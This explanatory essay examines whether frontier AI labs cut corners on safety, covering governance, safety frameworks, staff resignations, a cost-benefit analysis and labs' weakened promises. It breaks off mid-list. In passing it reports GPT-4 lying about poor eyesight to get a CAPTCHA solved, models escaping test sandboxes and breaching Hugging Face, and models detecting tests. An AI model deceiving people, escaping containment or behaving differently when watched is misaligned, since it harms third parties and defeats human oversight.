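# Do frontier AI labs cut corners on safety, and why do their own staff often believe otherwise?

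## What frontier labs do about safety, and what is in dispute

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually listed as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They employ people to keep their models from causing harm, and they publish policies on the most dangerous abilities a model might acquire. Critics, many of them former employees, say the companies still neglect safety because caution costs money and rivals are close behind. Many people inside the companies disagree, often because they know and respect the colleagues who do this work.

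The two sides agree more than one might expect about the stakes. Anthropic planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology it sells, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*. They disagree about whether the companies' efforts match a danger of that size.

### Who the labs are and who controls them

OpenAI and Anthropic make most of their money by selling access to their models. People pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot, and businesses pay according to how much text their software sends through a model. Anthropic focuses more on businesses, and OpenAI more on the general public. In late 2025, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) put Anthropic's share of business use at 32%, against 25% for OpenAI and 20% for Google, while consumers were sending OpenAI more than 2.5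 billion prompts a day. Anthropic has since grown much larger, taking in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising instead.

In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the board of directors, and the board hires and fires the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed this arrangement so that someone other than investors has some control over the board.

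OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled the business and appointed its directors. The business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The committee that oversees safety belongs to the Foundation's board, as OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 account of its procedures.

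Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives directors a lot of discretion. It allows them to delay a profitable product for the sake of safety, but does not require them to put safety first.

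The more unusual part is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The Trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing and is mainly used to elect and remove certain directors. In 2023 it could elect one of five directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Its appointees became a majority in April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, Anthropic announced. It now elects four of seven directors. The trustees also advise the board and management, and they pick their own successors in consultation with Anthropic.

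The Trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei; its directors would have to do that, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Its stock also carries no vote on whether a given model goes on sale. The seven co-founders control the outcome of most stockholder votes, because a company they own together holds a single share worth 50.1% of the votes. That share also elects the remaining three directors. The board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

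Critics have questioned how secure the Trust itself is. Before the Trust had its board majority and before Anthropic's stock market filing, AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks the labs' safety practices, objected that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and that Anthropic had not published how large. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the new filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He also thought the Trust looked like a body for good corporate governance and not much like one for AI safety. If he is right about the votes, the Trust protects Anthropic's mission rather well against outside investors but much less well if the founders change their minds. That balance shifts if enough founders leave. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic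 AI Incident*, in International Business Times, reports that once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share lapses.

The other labs have nothing comparable. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, and SpaceX's stock market listing in 2026 concentrated power with Elon Musk, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* noted.

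### The kinds of safety work

"Safety" at a lab covers at least five jobs, and they differ a good deal in how well anyone knows how to do them.

The most visible safety work at frontier labs is safeguarding products. Staff train models to refuse certain requests, run automatic filters over what users type and what the models answer, and close the accounts of people who abuse them. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that its platform safety teams write usage rules, monitor how people use the models, enforce the rules, and pass what they learn back to the safety teams that work on models at earlier stages.

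Other staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, breaking into computer systems, or carrying out long tasks on their own. OpenAI describes its tests in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a set of company reports on AI risk. They include red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. These tests measure what a model can do, but it is harder to find out whether the model would do it in ordinary use.

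A lab's security has to prevent outsiders from stealing a model, which is a very large file of numbers, and prevent the model from getting out by itself. In the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and breached another company, Hugging Face, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* recounts.

Alignment research aims to make a system's goals and behavior match what people intend. If it succeeded completely, much of the other work would matter less, since a model with dangerous abilities would have no inclination to misuse them, though a person might still try. It is also the least mature of the five. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published policies of twelve companies and found their measures against loss of control badly underdeveloped. The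 companies typically described open research questions instead of safeguards.

Finally, labs monitor the models they use internally. Their engineers use a new model before customers do, often as an agent that writes and runs code with little supervision, so it can do damage even if it is never released. OpenAI now treats internal use as a separate stage, in which staff test the model's alignment and closely monitor its behaviour.

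A company can therefore have hundreds of people doing useful work on safety while the hardest part remains unsolved. The number of safety staff is not very informative unless we know which of these jobs those people do.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Its core is a set of rules that require certain protections if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Twelve companies published frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

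OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a typical example, has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field may not go to customers until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability must have these safeguards during development too, whether or not the company plans to sell it.

Frameworks began as voluntary promises but now have some legal force. Companies can show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the regulator. A California law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Stelling and colleagues note that nobody can yet say with confidence what counts as a violation. OpenAI (2026) responded to these rules in May with a second document, the Frontier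 Governance Framework, which matches its practices to them, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach.

Stelling and colleagues scored these documents on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the youth of the field may explain some of the low scores but not all of them. A common weakness was the use of phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. The scores measure only what companies wrote down in 2025, and a lab may do more or less than that.

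A system card is the report that a lab publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. It covers one model, while the framework sets the lab's general policy. A well-known early example is OpenAI's card for GPT-4, from March 2023. It describes a test in which the model tried to get a gig worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. A good card includes results like this, even when they embarrass the company. But the lab writes the card itself, so readers see only the tests that it chose to run and report.

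### From training to launch

OpenAI, which released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review between stages.

During research, engineers keep the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it from reaching the outside world. In August, as OpenAI's models approached the Critical threshold for hacking, the company paused frontier training and tightened its controls, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for development. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each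 step.

Under the framework, a finding like that goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior safety staff from across the company. The group judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, or ask for more tests or stronger protections, as OpenAI explained when it revised the framework. The company's leadership may accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

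So the safety staff advise at every stage but, on paper, cannot block a model at any of them. A rule forbids shipping a model without sufficient safeguards, but the leadership has the final say on whether the safeguards are sufficient. If leaders nearly always follow the panel's advice, the panel effectively has a veto, but an outsider who reads only the framework could not tell whether they do. Later the same month, OpenAI withheld a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, publicly explained why. Either a powerful safety team or a cautious chief executive could have produced that result.

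Other labs are often less clear about who decides. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from most of the twelve frameworks who makes the final decision or can veto it. They also looked for a senior executive specifically responsible for risk, a common post in banks, but only Anthropic described something similar in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, a team that checks whether the rest of the company follows the rules.

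### The dispute

Critics say the companies know the danger but do too little about it because doing more would slow them down. Jacob Coxon, who did research at Anthropic and OpenAI, warned in September 2026 that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and argued that the major labs were not doing enough to manage the risk. Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, found it "kind of crazy" that companies were pressing on after a summer of incidents with models they could not fully control.

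The insiders reply that safety is a large part of their daily work. Jain described OpenAI's standard for releases as "extremely high". Anthropic told investors that capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing" in its culture. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's argument that business customers want models they can understand and control. Many employees are also confident because they personally know able and sincere people who are working on the problem.

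These positions address different questions: whether the staff are sincere, whether the effort is adequate to the risk, and what explains the gap, if there is one. The reactions to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra show how easy it is to confuse these questions. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute called the decision "a welcome sign" that OpenAI was taking safety seriously. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge thought it showed how much more the company had to do to make its products safe. Both may well be right, because Cohn was talking about whether the company is sincere and Neff about how much progress it has made.

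Critics claim that labs' safety efforts fall short and that commercial pressure is the reason. Someone could accept the first claim but reject the second, believing that nobody yet knows how to align a very capable system and that an unhurried lab would be stuck as well. Insiders reply that people at the labs are sincere and conclude that the efforts are adequate. That conclusion requires a further premise about how much sincere people in a company can find out and how much they can stop.

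## What it means to cut corners on safety

To cut corners is to take less care than some standard requires. People who accuse AI labs of it often leave the standard unstated, and they can mean at least four different things:

1. The lab broke its own promise. It published a rule, in a safety framework or elsewhere, and then did not follow it.
2. The lab tested a model less, or faster, than its usual practice called for.
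3. The lab takes less care than other industries whose mistakes can kill many people, such as aviation and nuclear power.
4. Nobody knows how to make the planned systems safe, so going ahead is careless however hard the staff work.

These charges call for different evidence. To show that a lab broke a promise, a critic needs the text of the promise and a record of what the lab did. To show that testing has become less thorough, the critic needs to know how the lab tested its earlier models. Even then, a shorter test may be just as good, since automation can let a team do in a week what used to take a month. A comparison with aviation requires an argument that AI resembles aviation in the ways that matter. The last charge is mostly about the state of a science, so the staff's good conduct cannot refute it unless they solve the problem.

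A lab can be innocent of the first two charges and guilty of the last two. For example, a lab might promise two weeks of testing before each release and always keep to it. It might spend two weeks on its newest model too, even though this one can work for days without supervision and break into computer systems. The lab would have kept its word and followed its usual practice, and everyone there might be honest and diligent. But one tired engineer could switch off the monitoring by mistake, a weakness that designers of nuclear plants try hard to rule out. The tests also could not show whether the model behaved well because it is safe or because it detected that it was being tested.

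Judging labs only by their own promises also favors labs that promise little, because they have less to break. Vague phrases such as "may consider", which Stelling and colleagues found in many safety frameworks, make a broken promise harder to prove without making anyone safer. A lab that sets a demanding rule and narrowly fails to meet it has broken a promise, but it may still be the most careful lab in the industry.

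Critics and insiders probably disagree partly because of this ambiguity. An employee who has never seen a colleague skip a test will hear "cutting corners" as an insult to people they know, and will truthfully deny it. The critic may have meant something else, which the denial does not address. Two resignations in the autumn of 2026 show how this happens.

### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". He added that many executives and senior researchers expressed more fear in private than to the press.

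Coxon worried that competition would lead AI labs to cut corners on safety, but he did not accuse either company of breaking a rule or skipping a test. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios interview, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he also said, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, summarized his view: the safety work is inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake. The words "inadequate" and "fake" are Stanciuc's and do not appear in the thread, but they fit what Coxon said elsewhere.

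Coxon objected that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and argued that a company should be extraordinarily confident that no better path exists before it tries to solve alignment in a hurry. He thought a better path would be for American labs to agree to slow down, perhaps with a temporary ban on making models more capable.

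This is a version of the fourth charge, and its strength depends largely on whether labs can coordinate. Racing is hard to defend if they can, but if they can't, Anthropic's reasoning looks better, since a careful company in the lead may do less harm than a careless one. Coxon put the burden of proof on those who race, without showing that coordination would work. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* recounts that within days the leaders of rival labs agreed it was time to slow down. This is some evidence that Anthropic's staff had been too pessimistic about their rivals, though a company gives up very little by agreeing in public.

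Others had made the charge before Coxon. Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI after four years, wrote on X that "No lab has a solution to AI alignment today" (Fortune, 2025). He added that faster racing made it less likely that anyone would find one in time. Some people who stayed at the labs agree that the problem is unsolved. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Judging by what each has done, he and Coxon disagree about whether a responsible person can keep working at the company in the meantime.

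### Robinson's essay on OpenAI

David Robinson's complaint was mostly about the third charge. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. He explained his resignation on 3 October in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

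Robinson blamed the way OpenAI works, not his colleagues, whom he called "smart" and hard-working (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI releases systems in stages and strengthens its safeguards as problems appear, which it calls iterative deployment and Robinson calls trial and error. The method "guarantees periodic failures", he wrote (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*), and the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted "something much closer to perfection the first time" (quoted from his essay in *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*).

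He took nuclear plants and busy airports as his models. In a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he described an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. The passengers are still safe because other checks keep the mistake from causing a crash. He wrote in the essay that AI companies do not know how to build such systems, "but other people do".

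Redundant checks can greatly reduce the chance of missing a fault. Suppose that each of two inspectors misses one fault in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one fault in ten thousand. But if the same thing fools them both, the second inspector adds almost nothing. AI labs have good reason to worry about this. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports Robinson's warning that models are getting better at detecting tests and may behave differently once in use. A model that recognises one test may well recognise the next four, so five tests could give little more assurance than one.

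More aviation-style checks would therefore help most against human error, and less against a model that is actively evading them. Robinson seems to have seen this. In remarks quoted by Mint, he said that companies should rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and that before anyone creates significantly more capable systems, researchers need new science to ensure that models "will make safe choices when we aren't looking". Hiring nuclear engineers would partly meet the first request, but no industry has experts who can meet the second.

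This argument doesn't depend on OpenAI having broken a promise. Even if the company had followed every line of the framework that Robinson helped write, he could still say that the framework requires too little.

OpenAI replied that it does not let its models outgrow its ability to manage and secure them, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. A spokesperson also mentioned tighter security in research and testing, more work with outside testers and better live monitoring. The company had just withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which supports its claim about holding back models. The reply is less convincing on Robinson's central point, which was that OpenAI tends to find the limits of what it can manage by crossing them. The company can't reliably keep its models within those limits unless it knows where they are.

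### When trial and error works

The best argument for iterative deployment is that some faults appear only in use. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million. A team that tries 10,000 typical prompts before launch has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. OpenAI was handling 2.5 billion prompts a day in late 2025, and at that volume the fault would appear about 2,500 times a day. Testers can improve their odds by focusing on prompts where they expect trouble, but that doesn't help them find faults nobody has anticipated.

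Gradual release also lets a company make its mistakes while its models are still weak. A lab that kept everything secret until it had a very powerful system would have no experience handling misuse, and the public would not be used to living with the technology. Even Robinson told WBOI that the approach "worked well when we were dealing with chatbots".

Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that aviation and nuclear power, the industries he admires, also acquired their procedures through disasters that killed thousands of people. Aviation's current safety record took a century of crashes and investigations to achieve, so it is a little unfair to ask a young industry to start with the same record.

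This is a good argument as long as someone notices the failure, the damage is small enough to bear, the company can stop the system and undo most of the harm, and what it learns applies to the next model. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice usually meets these conditions reasonably well. Users complain and the company corrects the model. Some users may already have been harmed, but the fault does not spread by itself.

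An agent that acts on other people's computers is harder to stop. A crashed aircraft does not make the next one more likely to crash, and investigators can study the wreckage for as long as they need. A model that copied itself onto machines outside the lab might keep running after its developers had found the fault. If it also hid its behaviour, they might not find the fault at all. Tom's Hardware reports Robinson's view that labs take less care than a nuclear plant, even though an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than a meltdown. Learning from failures loses its main advantage when a failure can't be reversed, because nobody can then use the lesson.

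The word "deployment" is also too narrow, because models can cause harm during testing. Releasing a model in stages limits who can use it and for what, but doesn't prevent that harm. The models that caused alarm in the summer of 2026, including those that breached Hugging Face, had broken out of test environments. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that OpenAI and Anthropic announced such escapes about a week apart.

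These incidents did what small failures are supposed to do, as a defender of the method can point out. They frightened people, both companies paused some evaluations, and nobody permanently lost control of a model. That would be reassuring if a bad failure always came before a terrible one, but I know of nothing that guarantees this.

### The view that the danger is exaggerated

All of this assumes that a catastrophe is a serious possibility. If it isn't, the critics are holding labs to a safety standard meant for much more dangerous technology.

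Several prominent figures have taken that view. In 2015 Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's deep-learning team, compared fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." Both remarks predate the incidents of 2026, and either man might put it differently today. The argument that dangerous AI is remote is clearly weaker now that Astra has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. But that threshold is still far short of human extinction, so a sceptic can accept that dangerous AI is no longer remote and still doubt that it will wipe out humanity.

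After Coxon resigned, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible, Hindustan Times reports. He also called Amodei's concerns a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware. Yet he said that if the experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", and he pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies may face for rogue agents. Huang could agree that a lab had broken its promises or was laxer than an airport without contradicting himself, because his objection is to slowing the whole industry over a disaster he does not expect. Nvidia would lose sales in a slowdown, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but does not refute it.

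Sceptics also fairly complain that high estimates of extinction risk from AI are personal judgements with no record of past cases to support them, though estimates close to zero lack such a record too. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK's AI safety institute, puts the chance of extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, which notes that nobody can test such predictions.

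### How much care a lab owes

Economists and lawyers have a standard way to ask whether someone took enough care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was at fault for leaving a barge unattended before it broke loose and sank. He proposed comparing three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). The owner is negligent if he omits a precaution when

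B < P × L.

Most precautions remove only part of a risk, so P should really be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

Suppose a lab could delay a new model by six weeks for more testing, at a cost of $8 billion. That is about what Anthropic took in over six weeks in the third quarter of 2026, and it overstates the cost, since a lab would keep selling its older models. Suppose also that the catastrophe to be avoided is the death of all 8 billion people. At $1 million per life, the loss would be $8 quadrillion. This is a low figure, since American regulators use more than $10 million per life. If the extra testing removes 1% of whatever risk the model carries, and the model has a 1 in 10 chance of causing the catastrophe, the delay prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.01 × $8 quadrillion, or $8 trillion.

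| Chance that the model causes the catastrophe | Expected loss that the delay prevents | Should the lab delay, at a cost of $8 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $8 trillion | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $80 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8 billion | Break-even |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $80 million | No |

The lab has the same staff and runs the same tests in both rows. It is grossly negligent in the top row and sensible in the bottom one only because the probability differs, and Hubinger and Huang disagree about that probability.

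Hubinger's figure covers all AI over ten years, so it doesn't apply to a single model. But if we spread a 10% risk evenly over a hundred major releases, each carries a risk of roughly 1 in 1,000, and the delay is still worth ten times its cost. On these assumptions, a sceptic who defends the lab has to put the risk from each model below 1 in 10,000, which takes a good deal of confidence about a technology that keeps surprising its developers.

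A sceptic could raise other objections. I made up the one-hundredth, and six more weeks of testing might achieve nothing, particularly if the tests cannot catch a model that detects them. If a rival releases a similar model in the meantime, the world may be no safer for the delay. Delay can also lead to deaths, for instance by holding up medical research, and these count as part of the burden. Some people distrust any calculation in which a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss can justify almost any expense. Even in the bottom row, the test would require any equally effective precaution that cost less than $80 million.

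The test counts harm to everyone, but a company's owners can lose only what the company is worth. Suppose a lab worth $2 trillion considers only its owners' money. Even with a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe, the six-week delay saves the owners an expected $2 billion and costs them $8 billion, so they would do better to release the model on time.

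## What labs promised, how they tested, and what they changed

A company whose owners lose money when it delays has reason to make safety promises while they demand little of it, and to regret them when it has to keep them. Labs have put many such promises in writing, so outsiders can compare them with what the labs did. This comparison helps in judging two of the accusations, that labs break their promises and that they test their models less than they used to. A lab can also change a promise before having to keep it, either openly or in the hope that few people notice.

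### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means the chips and chip time that a lab needs to train and run models. It is a lab's main expense, and its researchers compete for it.

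The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said the team never came close to receiving its 20%. The team received a much smaller quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for more.

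One of these people said that OpenAI had never told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% at first and nearly all the rest in the last year. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not comment. Five of them said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning, in which case the boardroom dispute cannot fully explain it.

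In a letter to US senators that summer, OpenAI wrote that the pledge had always covered "safety efforts happening across our company", not one team, and that it was still honouring it. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote there that it expected "many teams to contribute". But the letter also broadened the purpose of the compute from aligning superintelligence to "AI safety", which includes the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. In the announcement, OpenAI had described that as separate work it was already doing. Under the broader wording, it could count compute used to filter chatbot conversations towards the pledge.

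The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, took it to mean 20% of the company's computing resources, as many people did. OpenAI later put its capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or roughly 2% of the 2025 capacity. Contracts for future chips might raise that share, but a lab could keep this pledge to the letter and still spend a shrinking share of its resources on the problem.

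The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI might still keep the literal pledge, but nobody outside the company can tell without a published count. OpenAI quietly weakened the promise by widening its purpose, and the team at the centre of the announcement did not get the compute its members reasonably expected.

### The teams OpenAI dissolved

OpenAI later broke up two more teams. AGI Readiness advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. OpenAI dispersed the team in October 2024 when its head, Miles Brundage, left, saying that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, a very small team that mostly explained the company's mission to staff and the public, though Gizmodo counts it as the apparent successor to Superalignment. OpenAI made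 the team's leader, Josh Achiam, "chief futurist". He later resigned, four days before news that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving too.

Salib, a law professor, thought the end of Superalignment showed that OpenAI had abandoned safety. He argued that a company that considered its work an existential threat ten months earlier cannot responsibly disband the team working on that threat, whatever it has learned since. He rejected the possibility that the team's work had become obsolete, because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to equally prestigious jobs making AI more capable.

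He overlooks a third possibility, that a company can close a team and continue its work elsewhere. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described something like this in their reply to Leike. They wanted less theory about future systems and more testing of models under development, with "harmony of safety and capabilities". OpenAI still has a head of alignment, Mia Glaese, who took over Heidecke's teams.

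OpenAI never promised to keep AGI Readiness or Mission Alignment, so closing them broke no promise. Whether closing Superalignment broke one is less clear, because the company had announced a four-year plan for it. Spreading safety work across a company has drawbacks even when every researcher keeps a job. A separate team has a budget that someone can check and a leader who can complain in public. According to Kahn, when Sutskever left, Superalignment lost the only person with enough influence to get it compute. Researchers scattered across product teams are likely to have even less influence, and outsiders would find it hard to tell if their work was shrinking.

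### Shorter tests

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the paper. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

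OpenAI and the employee could both be telling the truth. The Preparedness Framework of the time required staff to test a model and grade its risks before release, but set no minimum number of days. If staff did both before release, OpenAI kept its promise. The employee was applying a different standard, that a company should find out whether a model is safe before committing to launch it.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers now had only days to test some new OpenAI models. Testers of GPT-4 had had six months, and one said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Heidecke thought the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

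That answer is reasonable for a fixed list of questions, but it doesn't cover finding an ability that nobody thought to put on the list, which took two months with GPT-4. However, GPT-4 was a large step beyond its predecessor. Many later releases are small steps from a model the lab has already studied, so they may need less time.

OpenAI does not really dispute that it moves faster. After Heidecke's departure, its research chief, Mark Chen, said that release cycles "have come down greatly" and that the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", Gizmodo reports. The claim that OpenAI spends less time on tests is therefore well supported. It is plausible that the tests are also worse, but settling that would require comparing what short and long tests find in the same model, and no lab has published such a comparison.

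### Late system cards

In July 2023 Google, OpenAI and several other companies promised the White House they would publish reports on all new significant models, including the results of safety tests. At the Seoul summit in May 2024 Google and xAI, among others, promised "public transparency" about how they carried out their safety commitments.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a system card. It published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller report after that. Google said the first release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In August 2025, sixty British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promise, which the company denied.

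Google kept to the wording of both promises, since neither set a deadline, but that is a weak defence. People could use the model during those three weeks, and the label "experimental" described Google's view of the product more than the harm it could do if misused. A report published after the public has the model cannot inform the decision to release it, which was much of the point of promising one.

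xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a card for it on 20 August, six weeks later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly, which is unusual between rivals. xAI had not signed the White House pledge, though, and its earlier releases had not set a standard for it to fall below. It did miss a target of its own. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said that it planned to release an updated version within three months, but the update took six. "Plan" is a softer word than "promise", but the company named the date itself and missed it.

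### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to say that it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

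This weakened the framework openly. The conditions are sensible, and OpenAI must announce any adjustment, so the public would at least hear of it. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that the new version also narrowed a commitment to test fine-tuned models (those given extra training that might bring out dangerous abilities), and that OpenAI's list of changes did not mention this.

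Anthropic already had a clause of this kind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research group GovAI, says that Anthropic's first safety framework allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, required only that a rival had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

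### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

That framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has changed more than any other lab's, and Anthropic keeps the old versions online. The first version, from September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. It required Anthropic to pause if a model reached a level before its safeguards were in place.

After a year, Anthropic checked its own compliance and reported several small failures, which it still lists on the page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one field, the tests were not designed to show the safety margin the policy required, which was that a model be safe even if its successor had six times as much effective computing power behind it. Strictly speaking, these are broken promises,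 but they are minor, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing them. It often responded by changing the rule. In the new version of the policy, it doubled the interval between tests to six months and dropped the sixfold margin, saying that nobody could yet measure it with confidence.

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, collected a longer list in *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy*, an essay of late 2025. Three of his charges concern the text of the policy:

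- The first version had committed Anthropic to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause. The second version dropped this, and its list of changes does not say so.
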